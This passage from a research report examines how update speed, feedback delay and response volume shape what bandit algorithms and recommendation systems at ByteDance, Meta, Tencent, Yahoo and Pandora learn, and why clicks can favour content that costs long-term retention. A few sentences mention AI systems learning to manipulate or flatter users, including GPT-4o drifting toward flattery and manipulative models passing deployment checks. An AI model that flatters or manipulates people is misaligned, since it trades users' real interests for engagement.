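For T = 100 million, ignoring constants, K and logarithms, the formula gives these figures:

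| Batches | Number of choices made before each update | Regret | Compared with continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No updates | 100,000,000 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 215,000 | 215,000 | 22 times |
| 3 | 37,000 and 7.2 million | 37,000 | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 13,500, 1.6 million, 17 million and 55 million | 13,500 | 1.3 times |
| Continuous | Every choice | 10,000 | 1 |

A learner with five batches changes its rule only four times in 100 million choices, yet does nearly as well as one that updates after every response. Each extra batch roughly halves the distance between the exponent and its limit of 1/2, so on the order of log log T batches are enough to reach the minimax rate. With base-two logarithms, log log T is 4.7 for 100 million choices and only 5.3 for a trillion. Gao and colleagues also show that a learner gains almost nothing by choosing the length of each batch as it goes rather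 than in advance.

The minimax rate describes the hardest case, in which the gaps between the arms' average rewards are just small enough that the learner struggles to tell the arms apart. When the gaps are larger, the regret of a learner that updates continuously grows only as log T. A batched learner needs about log T batches to match this problem-dependent rate.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that with B batches, successive elimination has regret of at most about T^(1/B) × log T × the sum of 1/Δ. In their schedule, each batch shows a surviving variant about T^(1/B) times as often as the previous batch. A variant whose weakness becomes clear just after an update stays in use until the next one, so it can get that many times more views than necessary. For 100 million choices (T), the factor is 40 with five batches and 2.8 with eighteen.

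These schedules assume the learner picks its own update times. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies update times imposed from outside, as when a clinical trial releases its data only on fixed review dates. Qiao and Wu define α as the largest ratio of any batch's length to the number of responses collected before it. They show that the learner can keep regret to about √(αKT). If no batch is longer than all the earlier ones combined, α stays small and the learner does about as well as with continuous updating, up to logarithmic factors.

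How much the time between updates matters depends on how much data the system already has. An app with a year of records on the same variants loses almost nothing by going a day without updating, but the same delay would hurt an app that launched this morning. A system that starts with a batch of 1,000 responses and then doubles its data before each update needs only 17 updates to reach 100 million.

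Personalization makes the learner's task harder because the best variant may differ from person to person, but the learner still needs few updates. The algorithm in *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (Arya, 2025) estimates how a person will respond from the responses of the most similar earlier people, and it achieves nearly the best possible rate with a suitable schedule of batches. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that batching unavoidably worsens performance in such problems only when the number of batches is below the order of log log T.

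In simulations of headline choice at Yahoo, Mao and colleagues found that updating every five minutes instead of every minute lost almost no clicks, which is consistent with the theory.

### Reading only some of the responses

A system can also have fewer responses to learn from, even if they arrive promptly and it updates constantly. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) studied this case in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*. Their learner makes n predictions by combining the advice of N forecasters, and it finds out the true answer only when it asks, which it may do at most m times. Each answer shows how well every forecaster did, so it is more informative than a click, which is evidence about only one headline.

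*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) cites a lower bound on regret for a learner that follows N experts and sees only m of n responses. In the worst case, its regret is at least a constant times n × √(ln(N − 1)/m). A learner that sees every response can keep regret to about √(n × ln N), so seeing only m of them raises worst-case regret by a factor of roughly √(n/m).

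With 100 million predictions, reading 1% of the responses raises regret from about 10,000 to 100,000, and reading one in 10,000 raises it to a million, which is still only 1% of the predictions. Dividing the limit by n gives a loss per prediction of about √(ln N/m), which doesn't depend on n. So a platform with 100 million users that reads a million responses loses about as much per user as a platform with a million users that reads every response. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the loss per prediction approaches zero even if the number of responses read grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n.

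A learner that can decide which responses to read may need far fewer. The algorithm of Castro and colleagues reads a response mostly when its forecasters disagree. If a weighted share x of them predict "yes", it reads the response with a probability of about 4x(1 − x), which is 100% when they are evenly split, 36% when 90% agree and 4% when 99% agree. The algorithm keeps the usual worst-case guarantee. If one forecaster is better than all the others by at least Δ, it needs about √n/Δ² responses for n predictions. For 100 million predictions and a Δ of 0.1, that is about a million responses, or 1%. A cap on the number of responses would therefore slow a learner more if the learner had to sample them at random than if it could choose the most useful ones.

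### When what was learned expires

Delay and rare updates do little harm in stochastic problems because information stays useful. But much of what interests people changes. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes an extreme case in which the best choice changes once per delay period, so every response is out of date when it arrives and the learner can learn nothing.

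Suppose a story interests people for six hours. In an app's top slot, 8% of readers click on it during that time and 2% afterward, compared with 5% for the usual item. The slot gets 10,000 views an hour, so showing the better item gains 300 clicks an hour both before and after the drop. If feedback arrives d hours late, the app promotes the story d hours late and removes it d hours late, ignoring the time needed to gather enough responses.

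| Delay | Clicks gained while the story is popular | Clicks lost afterwards | Net effect of reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 0 | +1,800 |
| 1 hour | 1,500 | 300 | +1,200 |
| 3 hours | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 1,800 | −1,800 |

With a three-hour delay, the app does no better than if it had ignored the responses, and with a six-hour delay it does worse, because it promotes the story only once people have lost interest. Designers can reduce the damage by having the app drop news stories after a few hours, but this relies on their guess about how long interest lasts.

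The app loses these clicks again with every new story. Vernade and colleagues prove that if the best choice changes C times, regret is at least of the order of √(K(C + 1)T) + (C + 1)d, where d is the delay. The delay term is therefore d if the best choice never changes and 100d if it changes 99 times. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, found a similar interaction for learners that adjust a continuous quantity, such as a weight in a ranking formula. Their bound grows as √(dT(P + 1)), where P is the total distance that the best setting moves, so the effects of delay and change multiply.

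Infrequent updates do even more harm when rewards change. Esfandiari and colleagues consider two variants that earn nothing until a random moment, when one of them starts to earn the maximum reward every time. On average, half of the current batch remains then. The learner fixed its rule before the batch began, so it has only an even chance of showing the right variant. It therefore loses about a quarter of a batch's possible reward, or at least T/(4B) when T rounds are split into B batches.

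With 100 million choices and five batches, the loss is 5 million, compared with 13,500 when rewards are stable. Reducing it to 10,000 would take 2,500 batches. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the learner needs at least on the order of √(T/K) batches to match continuous updating, where T is the number of choices and K is the number of variants. For four variants, that is about 5,000 batches. This helps explain why ByteDance, whose videos and trends change by the hour, has found that shorter update intervals help its recommendation models.

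A system can avoid much of this loss if it has a fast signal that predicts the slow outcome. In Vernade and colleagues' example, a recommender sees at once whether someone downloads a book but learns only much later whether they read it. A book's popularity may change quickly, while the chance that a person reads a downloaded book stays the same. Their algorithm estimates popularity from recent downloads and the chance of reading from older data, so it loses reward to the delay only once, rather than after every change. In simulations with 8,000 choices, three changes and delays of up to 1,000 choices, it beat the ordinary methods that used only the slow outcome. Even a method that knew exactly when each change happened, but used only the slow outcome, kept losing reward at a steady rate when delays were long.

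The method uses a fast signal as a proxy for the slow outcome, which lets a system keep up with a changing world, but it works only if the signal determines the outcome. In another simulation, the outcome bypassed the signal 30% of the time, in a way that changed which variant was best. The algorithm failed to find the best variant, while a simpler method that ignored the signal succeeded.

The effect of a delay depends on how long it is compared with the lifetime of what the system is learning about. A three-hour delay makes feedback on a six-hour story much less useful, but it hardly affects a system that is learning whether frightening headlines get more clicks than calm ones, if the answer stays the same for years. Slower feedback mainly prevents a system from following passing interests. The weaknesses that a manipulative system could exploit, such as a liking for flattery, are probably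 more lasting, so delay alone would do little to prevent a system from learning them.

### What the theory leaves out

None of these bounds covers people who change in reaction to the system. Even the adversarial bounds of Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that the sequence of rewards doesn't depend on the learner's choices. Readers who see one dramatic headline after another may come to distrust or expect them. If that happens, the variant that would have done best with those readers earlier is a poor standard for judging the system's current choices.

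Regret also depends only on the reward that the system records. A news app that quickly finds its most clickable headline has low regret, even if that headline misleads readers. For the same reason, a restriction that doubles the app's regret may not harm its readers, and could even help them.

The analysis also assumes a fixed set of variants, and I think this third omission matters most for judging generative systems. For an app with four fixed headlines and 100 million readers, going from five batches to twenty lowers worst-case regret from about 13,500 to 10,000, a tiny reduction relative to the number of readers.

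But if a language model rewrites the last winner after each update, as in the earlier example of testing in rounds, the same change gives the app fifteen more chances to improve its headlines. A few updates are enough to choose among existing messages, but a system that writes new ones can keep improving with many more.

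## Update speed in deployed recommendation and advertising systems

Bandit theory predicts that a system choosing among a few stable variants needs very few updates. Recommendation platforms update far more often, and their engineers have spent years making updates even faster. The engineers' measurements show where the extra speed helps.

### From a viewer's tap to a changed model

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to learn from people within minutes. Like most large recommenders, it predicts how likely a person is to respond to an item. It stores what is particular to each user and each item in a list of numbers called an embedding. A shared neural network, which holds the patterns that apply to all users and items, turns these embeddings into a prediction.

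Suppose a viewer likes a cooking video. The system logs the like in one stream and the details of the original request, such as who was watching and which video appeared, in another. A program called a joiner matches the two by a key unique to that request to produce a training example. Training servers use the example to adjust their copy of the model, then send the changed parameters to the servers that choose what people see.

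ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes, so sending a whole model would take too long. Monolith instead sends only the embeddings that have changed, which are a small share of the total in any minute. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed embeddings take up about 400 megabytes. Monolith sends the shared network only once a day, when traffic is lowest, and they saw no conspicuous loss from this.

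### How much predictions improve

Engineers often judge these models by AUC, which for ads is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested different update intervals on seven days of public data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and cut the last two into 10, 50 or 100 chunks. The model predicted the clicks in each chunk before training on it. The three chunk sizes imitated updates about every five hours, every hour and every 30 minutes.

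| Update interval | AUC with online training | AUC without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Five-hour updates brought about two thirds of the gain from 30-minute updates, and hourly updates brought more than nine tenths.

ByteDance also spent a week comparing online training with batch training on a live advertising model. Online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% each day, over 30 times the relative gain on Criteo. The Criteo model was never more than two days out of date. The live batch model may have been much older, but Liu and colleagues don't report its age or its AUC. A live system also keeps receiving new ads that a model trained last week has no data on.

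The percentage from the live test is also hard to interpret. A 16% rise from an AUC of 79.4 would give 92, which is implausibly high for ad clicks, so the batch model probably started from a much lower score. The Criteo test is the better guide to the effect of changing the update interval, because the live test only compared online training with batch training.

The benefit of more frequent updates can differ greatly even on the same data. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, also used Criteo's data and found that going an hour without updates lowered AUC by 2.24% compared with updating every ten minutes. The drop was 0.19% on data from Avazu, another advertising company, and 1.29% on ByteDance's own data. Their models started from a checkpoint based on the first day of data, while Liu and colleagues'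 had five days of training. A model with less history probably gains more from each new hour of data, as batched-bandit theory would suggest.

At Meta, Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) found in *QuickUpdate* that a large recommendation model lost more than 0.6% of its accuracy when updates arrived seven hours late. Companies care about differences this small because they affect revenue. Yu and colleagues cite reports from ByteDance and Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

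### Live tests and new content

The most direct live test of delay comes from the Chinese company Tencent. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sends model updates to data centres in different regions in 2.4 seconds. For 15 days, the researchers ran two copies of a ranking model on a short-video service, each with 1% of the traffic. One copy learned from responses as they came in, and the other received its training data 20 minutes late.

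Without the delay, videos less than an hour old made up a 3.82% larger share of recommendations. People spent 1.68% more time watching, or about one extra minute per hour, and the share who opened the comments rose by 2.17%. The test changed only one stage of the recommendation process, and Sima and colleagues report larger improvements after speeding up other stages too.

*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed, that cut the age of the item embeddings used in an early ranking stage from about five minutes to 20 seconds. Views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and views of videos less than an hour old rose by 6–7%. Speed wasn't the only cause, because the new system could also store 50% more embeddings and scored videos that the old one had left effectively unranked. In an early prototype, adding the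 faster updates to the other changes increased resharing, but Na and colleagues give no figure for the increase.

New content probably explains why faster updates produced these gains when going from an hour to 30 minutes hardly mattered at Criteo. The system starts with almost no data on each new video, so the delay slows learning again with every upload, just as it did with every six-hour story in the news app. A 20-minute delay takes up a third of a video's first hour. For older videos, the system already has plenty of responses, and the next few minutes' worth add little.

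The same reasoning helps explain why engineers update different parts of a model at different speeds. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that item embeddings can gain substantially from near-immediate updates, whereas the shared network tolerates delays of tens of minutes. If viewers generally tend to finish videos that open with an argument, the shared network can learn that pattern, which will probably still hold tomorrow.

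### Volume on Yahoo's front page

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, measured the effect of feedback volume. Their algorithm, LinUCB, predicts how likely a reader is to click on each article, adds a margin that is larger when the prediction is less certain, and shows the article with the highest total. They tested it on records of about 36 million visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, for which Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random. They replayed these visits and kept only those in which LinUCB chose the article the reader had seen. Because the original choices were random, the click rate on the kept visits is a fair estimate of the click rate LinUCB would have had with live visitors.

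When LinUCB learned from all the data, it got 12.5% more clicks than a simple bandit algorithm that ignored differences between readers. Li and colleagues then let it learn from only a fraction of the responses. They also tested a version that shares information between articles, so that a click on one sports story, for example, raises its predictions for other sports stories.

| Share of responses used | Gain over random choice, separate articles | Gain over random choice, shared information |
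|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 73% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% |
| 5% | 57% | 59% |
| 1% | 38% | 48% |

With nine tenths of the responses removed, the first version lost less than a fifth of its gain, much as in the earlier calculation for 20 headlines. The version with shared information lost only about 7%. A cap on responses would therefore restrict a system less if it can generalize from one item to another.

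A more recent system also shows diminishing returns to volume. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music. With one week of training data, its ten best guesses included 18.0% of the tracks it was trying to predict. Two, four and eight weeks of data raised this to 21.3%, 23.9% and 25.2%.

The Yahoo replay gave LinUCB each response immediately. In a live system with delayed responses, LinUCB's scores would stay fixed between updates, so it would keep showing the same article to everyone with the same characteristics. If that article was a bad choice, thousands of readers might see it before an update corrected the scores. Thompson sampling is well suited to delayed or batched feedback because it makes new random draws for each reader, so it continues to try several plausible articles between updates.

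### Purchases that have not happened yet

A click usually comes within seconds, but someone may buy a product days after seeing an ad for it. Monolith's joiner keeps the details of recent requests in memory and moves older ones to disk so that it can still match a late purchase to the right ad.

In the meantime, the system needs a rule for handling clicks that have not led to a purchase. Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, with exponentially distributed delays averaging two days.

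| Time since the click | Share of purchases already made | Apparent purchase rate | Chance that a click without a purchase still leads to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 1 day | 39% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 7 days | 97% | 9.7% | 0.3% |

A model that assumed anyone who had not bought within an hour never would buy would underestimate the purchase rate by a factor of 50. Waiting a week would nearly remove the error, but the system would learn nothing about a new ad during the ad's first week.

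One solution is to model the delay as well. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase and m the average delay. The probability of seeing no purchase by time t is then

1 − p + p × e^(−t/m).

The first part, 1 − p, covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who haven't bought yet. The system chooses the values of p and m that best fit both the recorded purchases and the clicks that haven't led to a purchase so far. It can then learn from recent clicks without counting them all as failures.

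This works poorly when a product is new and its typical delay is unknown. A 10% purchase rate with an average delay of two days and a 5% rate with an average delay of one day both produce purchases from about 0.2% of clicks within the first hour. Even unlimited data from that hour would do little to distinguish the two cases.

Another method immediately records every click as a failure and adds a second, successful example if a purchase follows. With 100 clicks and 10 purchases, the model trains on 110 examples, of which 10 are successes, a rate b of 9.1%. The system can recover the true rate as b/(1 − b), which is 10%. This correction assumes the purchases have had time to arrive, so very recent clicks still make the estimated rate too low.

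### Why short videos produce so much feedback

Someone who watches each short video for an average of 20 seconds decides 180 times an hour whether to keep watching or swipe, while someone watching 45-minute episodes chooses what to watch next only once or twice. If 100 million people each watch short videos for an hour a day, the app collects 18 billion of these responses daily. Advertising systems work at a similar scale. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes ads models that train on tens of billions of examples a day.

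Each response to a video can also be more informative than a click on a headline. By the sample-size rule, detecting a 5% relative change takes 6,400 responses per variant if half of viewers finish a video, but about 415,000 for headlines with Upworthy's average click rate.

This makes some effects on a single person detectable. Comparing two kinds of video would take about 12,800 responses, which one viewer produces in 71 hours, or ten weeks at an hour a day. The earlier reader of 100 headlines a day, with a 5% click rate, would need nearly seven years to provide equally good evidence. The calculation assumes that the viewer's tastes stay the same and that each response is independent of the last, so the real time would probably be longer. Even so, an app could learn within months that a particular person is more likely to keep watching when a video makes them angry.

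### Current practice

Meta's model updates took three to six hours to reach users in 2021–22, 10 to 30 minutes a year or so later, and about one minute by 2025. Other companies also train continuously. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system for live streams on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. The system learns from responses as they arrive and also trains a reward model to estimate the engagement and commercial value of possible recommendations. The main model is optimized against these estimates only intermittently, to keep that model stable.

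Some systems still use slower schedules. The system in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) trains its full model once a day and updates only its embedding tables in between. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes live training for production models that need fresh data and the use of hourly stored data for experiments.

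Yandex Music's new recommender sends out an updated model every ten minutes, but a listener's response typically takes 45 minutes to affect the model, partly because the system waits at least 15 minutes to group a listener's actions into a session. In a week-long test, the recommender increased the number of active users by 4.53%. Because the whole system was new, the test doesn't show how much of that increase came from update speed. Yandex had not yet released the recommender to all users.

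However, the recommender can respond to a listener much sooner than 45 minutes. It uses a profile of their recent plays, skips and likes, which the system updates in real time, so a skipped song can change the next recommendation without any change to the model. A rule that limited only how often companies retrain their models would not affect this faster feedback.

Faster updates also leave less time for checks. The most cautious of Meta's three procedures tests a new model for tens of minutes, then runs it on 10% of servers for another 15 minutes before a full release. The fastest does only basic checks and relies on engineers' tools to detect and quickly reverse failures. Tencent's system takes 6.4 seconds to restore a model to its state from one minute earlier. These safeguards mainly check for broken models and worse recommendations, so a model that had become better at manipulating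 people might well pass.

### Prediction accuracy is not influence

Most of these measurements concern how well a model predicts responses, not how much it changes them. If an advertising system identified exactly which people were already going to buy a pair of shoes and showed the ad only to them, its predictions would be perfect, but the ad would change nobody's behaviour. A new slogan that doubled everyone's small chance of clicking, on the other hand, would leave AUC almost unchanged, because AUC depends on how the model ranks people and ads, not on the total number of clicks.

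Tencent's experiment comes closer to measuring influence, since it compared what people did under two versions of the same system. Removing a 20-minute delay led people to watch slightly more, perhaps because they preferred newer videos. The experiment did not measure whether they were glad to have watched more, or whether the videos changed what they believed or wanted. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to faster or slower versions, following them for weeks or months, and measuring these outcomes as well as engagement.

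## How response time decides which outcomes are optimized

A click on a misleading headline reaches a news app within a minute. The reader's disappointment may not appear in the app's data until she cancels her subscription months later. By then the app will have adjusted its headlines many times in response to clicks like hers.

Someone who sees 100 headlines a day in a news app gives it 9,000 responses in 90 days, but only one data point on whether she still uses it on day 90. An app that updates its rule for choosing headlines every hour will do so 2,160 times before that data point arrives. Even then, the app can't tell from it which of the 9,000 headlines made the difference. The app therefore optimizes mainly for clicks, even if its builders care more about loyal readers. As Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) write in *Impatient Bandits*, algorithms that optimize rewards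 seen before the next user arrives inevitably lean towards extremely short-term goals.

### A variant that wins clicks and loses readers

Suppose the app randomly assigns each reader to alarming headlines (style A) or plain ones (style B) and never switches her. Each reader sees one headline a day, and readers click on 5.25% of A's headlines and 5% of B's. After 90 days, 59.4% of A's readers and 60% of B's still use the app, and the rest have left at a steady rate. The sample-size rule gives how many readers per style the app needs to detect each difference. For simplicity, the click column treats every response as independent and ignores the readers who leave.

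| Days since the start | Readers needed to detect the difference in clicks | Readers needed to detect the difference in retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122,000 | 7.3 million |
| 7 | 17,400 | 1.1 million |
| 30 | 4,100 | 266,000 |
| 90 | 1,400 | 107,000 |

With 125,000 readers on each style, the app can detect A's lead in clicks on the first day, but it can't detect A's loss of readers until about day 73, because the loss develops slowly. On day 90, detecting the loss takes fewer readers than detecting the lead in clicks took on day 1.

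Running the test for 90 days doesn't help if the app still counts only clicks. By then A has 1% fewer readers than B, but they click 5% more, so A still brings in more clicks. If readers kept leaving at the same rates, B would overtake A in daily clicks only after about 14 months.

Most optimizing systems wouldn't keep a style fixed for that long. If a language model rewrites the headlines every day as variations on the previous day's winner, the app will have selected for clicks 90 times before the first 90-day retention figure arrives, and that figure reflects the style used three months earlier.

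None of this matters if the headlines that win clicks also keep readers. The harm depends on how often fast and slow outcomes conflict.

### How often short and long tests disagree

Companies usually decide on changes before they can observe slow outcomes. A typical test lasts three days to three months, while companies track their long-term goals by the quarter or the year, according to *Evaluating for the long term*, which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

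Most of the experts thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence against the idea that fast metrics usually mislead, but it has gaps. Two months is too short to detect some effects, and companies tend to reserve their longest tests for their most important changes. They also end tests early when the first results look very bad. At a company that runs 10,000 tests a year, even a 5% rate of disagreement would affect about 500 decisions, though some of the disagreements would be due to chance.

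The experts said reversals were more common in changes to content quality, in aggressive charging by games, and in pricing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the cases below, and the later workshop paper adds the other two.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and then rose above the comparison group's |
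| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | Impressions (posts viewed) rose about 0.4% after one month | These users were less active after two years |
| Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

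A company that judged these changes after two or three weeks would probably have made the wrong choice in all four.

Large platforms can check for slow harm. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group, whose members get none of the changes. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of all the changes over a long period. But if the other users are worse off, the comparison doesn't show which changes caused the harm.

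### Notifications and advertisements

Fast and slow outcomes can conflict when a system sends notifications, because each one can bring an immediate visit while annoyance builds up gradually. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by analysts at Meta, reports that Facebook visits fell when people were sent only a few notifications. The analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they ran the test for a year. Visits slowly recovered and then rose above their original level. The article gives no percentages for the loss or the gain, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

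Instagram had a related problem with a model that chose notifications by their predicted click rate. Meta (2022) replaced it with one that estimates how much difference each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, probably because many people who clicked would have opened the app anyway. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) warned that repetitive notifications can come to feel like spam and lead people to turn notifications off. Instagram then also stops learning how those people respond to them.

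Google studied whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which its researchers call ads blindness. This is hard to measure because showing more ads immediately changes the number of clicks, and even small fluctuations in that immediate effect can hide a gradual change in people's habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers separated the two effects. After showing two groups different ads for months, they showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

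This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happened, they also picked a new group each day from people who normally saw the standard ads, and showed them the altered ads for that day only. They compared this group with people who had seen the altered ads all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so they differed only in which ads they had seen before.

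*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes studies, usually about three months long, of people's willingness to click on Google's ads. Across ten changes to the ads system, this willingness drifted towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, mainly because of the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on. Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both the business and users.

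The music service Pandora ran a still longer test, which Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to nine advertising schedules and kept them on those schedules for 21 months. Including the control group, the experiment covered nearly 35 million people. Listeners on the lightest schedule heard an average of 2.7 ads an hour, and those on the heaviest heard 5.0.

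In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect grew for more than a year before levelling off, and a one-month test would have found only about a third of it. Of the lost listening, 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't use it at all that month. An algorithm that learned only from how long people listened in a day would have missed most of the loss.

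Detecting slow effects can also require a very large audience. Even with 35 million listeners, the margin of error on that 2.1% estimate was 0.23 points. With a hundredth of the audience, the margin would have been about 2.3 points, too wide to be sure that the ads had any effect.

In a newer experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension that either hid nearly all ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%. Relative to the change in advertising, this effect is about as large as Pandora's long-run effect. Both results suggest that people tolerate a lot of advertising, so a platform can add ads for a long time before its usage drops noticeably.

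### Why impulsive choices mislead a platform

Slow outcomes also matter because people's first reactions can differ from their considered judgements. Kleinberg and colleagues work out the consequences in their model of an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose someone is watching short videos. Let v be the average value of a video to her reflective self, and W the value of what she would otherwise do with that time. After each video, she still wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her watching after each video with probability p. Then

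average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wanted to watch, and the second covers the ones she watched after she had had enough. Each of those extra videos has no value to her and leaves her worse off by W.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the videos harder to stop watching has the following effects.

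| Impulsive pull (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

The app could also reach 14 videos per session by keeping them interesting for longer, with q raised to 0.93 and p left at 0. Her benefit would then be 7 instead of 1, but the average session length would be the same. The thumbs-up ratings that helped push GPT-4o towards flattery have a similar weakness, since users give them before finding out whether the advice was good.

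Return visits are more informative than session length because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. In this example, she keeps coming back as her benefit falls from 5 to almost 0, then quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value of p that maximizes session length leaves the user with no net benefit. Adding retention to the app's goals wouldn't change that value, because she quits only when p rises above it.

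The model assumes that people correctly estimate what they gain from an app. In a real audience, those who benefit least would probably leave first, which would give the platform an earlier warning. A stronger impulsive pull (a higher p) can also help users, up to a point, if more gripping videos are also more valuable.

### Content that provokes visible reactions

Some content gets more feedback than other content of the same value. People may argue under an angry post but read a careful explanation without responding. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024), Dai, Flanigan and colleagues study what happens when a platform is designed only to show people what benefits them but learns an item's value only when someone reacts.

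Each item i has a feedback rate f, the probability that showing it produces a reaction the platform can observe. They define two measures over T recommendations:

- The arm pull count (APC) is the expected number of times the algorithm shows item i. "Arm" is the bandit theorists' word for a variant.
- The feedback observation count (FOC) is the expected number of times the algorithm shows item i and observes a reaction.

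It follows that FOC = f × APC. Dai and colleagues study how each measure changes when f rises and the item's value stays the same. They built three methods that adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to handle missing reactions. All three keep regret low, but they treat provocative content differently.

| Method | Effect of a higher f on times shown (APC) | Effect on reactions observed (FOC) |
|---|---|---|
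| Show the chosen item a fixed number of times, then choose again | Almost none | Rises |
| Keep showing the chosen item until someone reacts | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same |
| Show the chosen item more times if its feedback rate is higher | Rises or stays about the same | Rises |

Suppose an algorithm needs 100 reactions to establish that an item is poor. If it waits for reactions, it shows a quiet item with a 2% feedback rate about 5,000 times and a provocative one with a 10% rate about 1,000 times. The provocative item reaches fewer people because the algorithm detects sooner that it is poor. The method in the last row can have the opposite effect, because its blocks would be about 8% longer for the provocative item.

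Dai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 100 items each, using two algorithms that wait for reactions and one designed for changing rewards. On average, all three showed items with higher feedback rates somewhat less often (correlations of −0.23 to −0.33) but received more reactions to them (0.43 to 0.74). The additional reactions matter if creators make more of whatever gets reactions, or if the reactions are angry reposts that other users see.

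So provocative content doesn't spread further just because platforms learn about it faster. In this model, however, a reaction is only information about an item's value. But most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted reactions, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a reaction counts as success in itself. Many participants in their workshop had found that lower-quality content attracted more engagement. Ranking by something other than predicted reactions would remove this direct reward for provocation, but the learning algorithm would still affect how often people saw provocative posts.

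### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

Many platforms now define success over weeks or months, as McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of *Impatient Bandits*. To avoid waiting that long for every decision, platforms can predict the long-term outcome from early responses. One way to do this is with a surrogate index. Analysts train a model on past users whose long-term outcomes are known, so that it predicts those outcomes from early behaviour. They then apply the model to everyone in a new test and compare the average predictions across variants.

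The two headline styles illustrate how this can go badly wrong. Suppose that, in past records, readers whose click rate is one point higher are two points more likely to stay for 90 days, because people with more free time both click more and stay longer. Style A raises the click rate by 0.25 points, so the index predicts a 0.5-point rise in retention, but A actually lowers retention by 0.6 points.

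Pandora's data provide a real example of this kind of error. When Goli and colleagues estimated the effects of advertising from ordinary records instead of the randomized experiment, the results suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. The experiment showed that more ads increased them.

For the index to be right, early behaviour must cause the later outcome, and the change being tested must affect that outcome only through early behaviour. The relationship between early behaviour and the later outcome must also hold in the new test. Many of the experts in *Evaluating for the long term* doubted that these conditions hold on their platforms, but two organizations had found that changes in their indexes closely tracked changes in long-term outcomes. An index can misestimate the size of an effect and still lead to the right decision.

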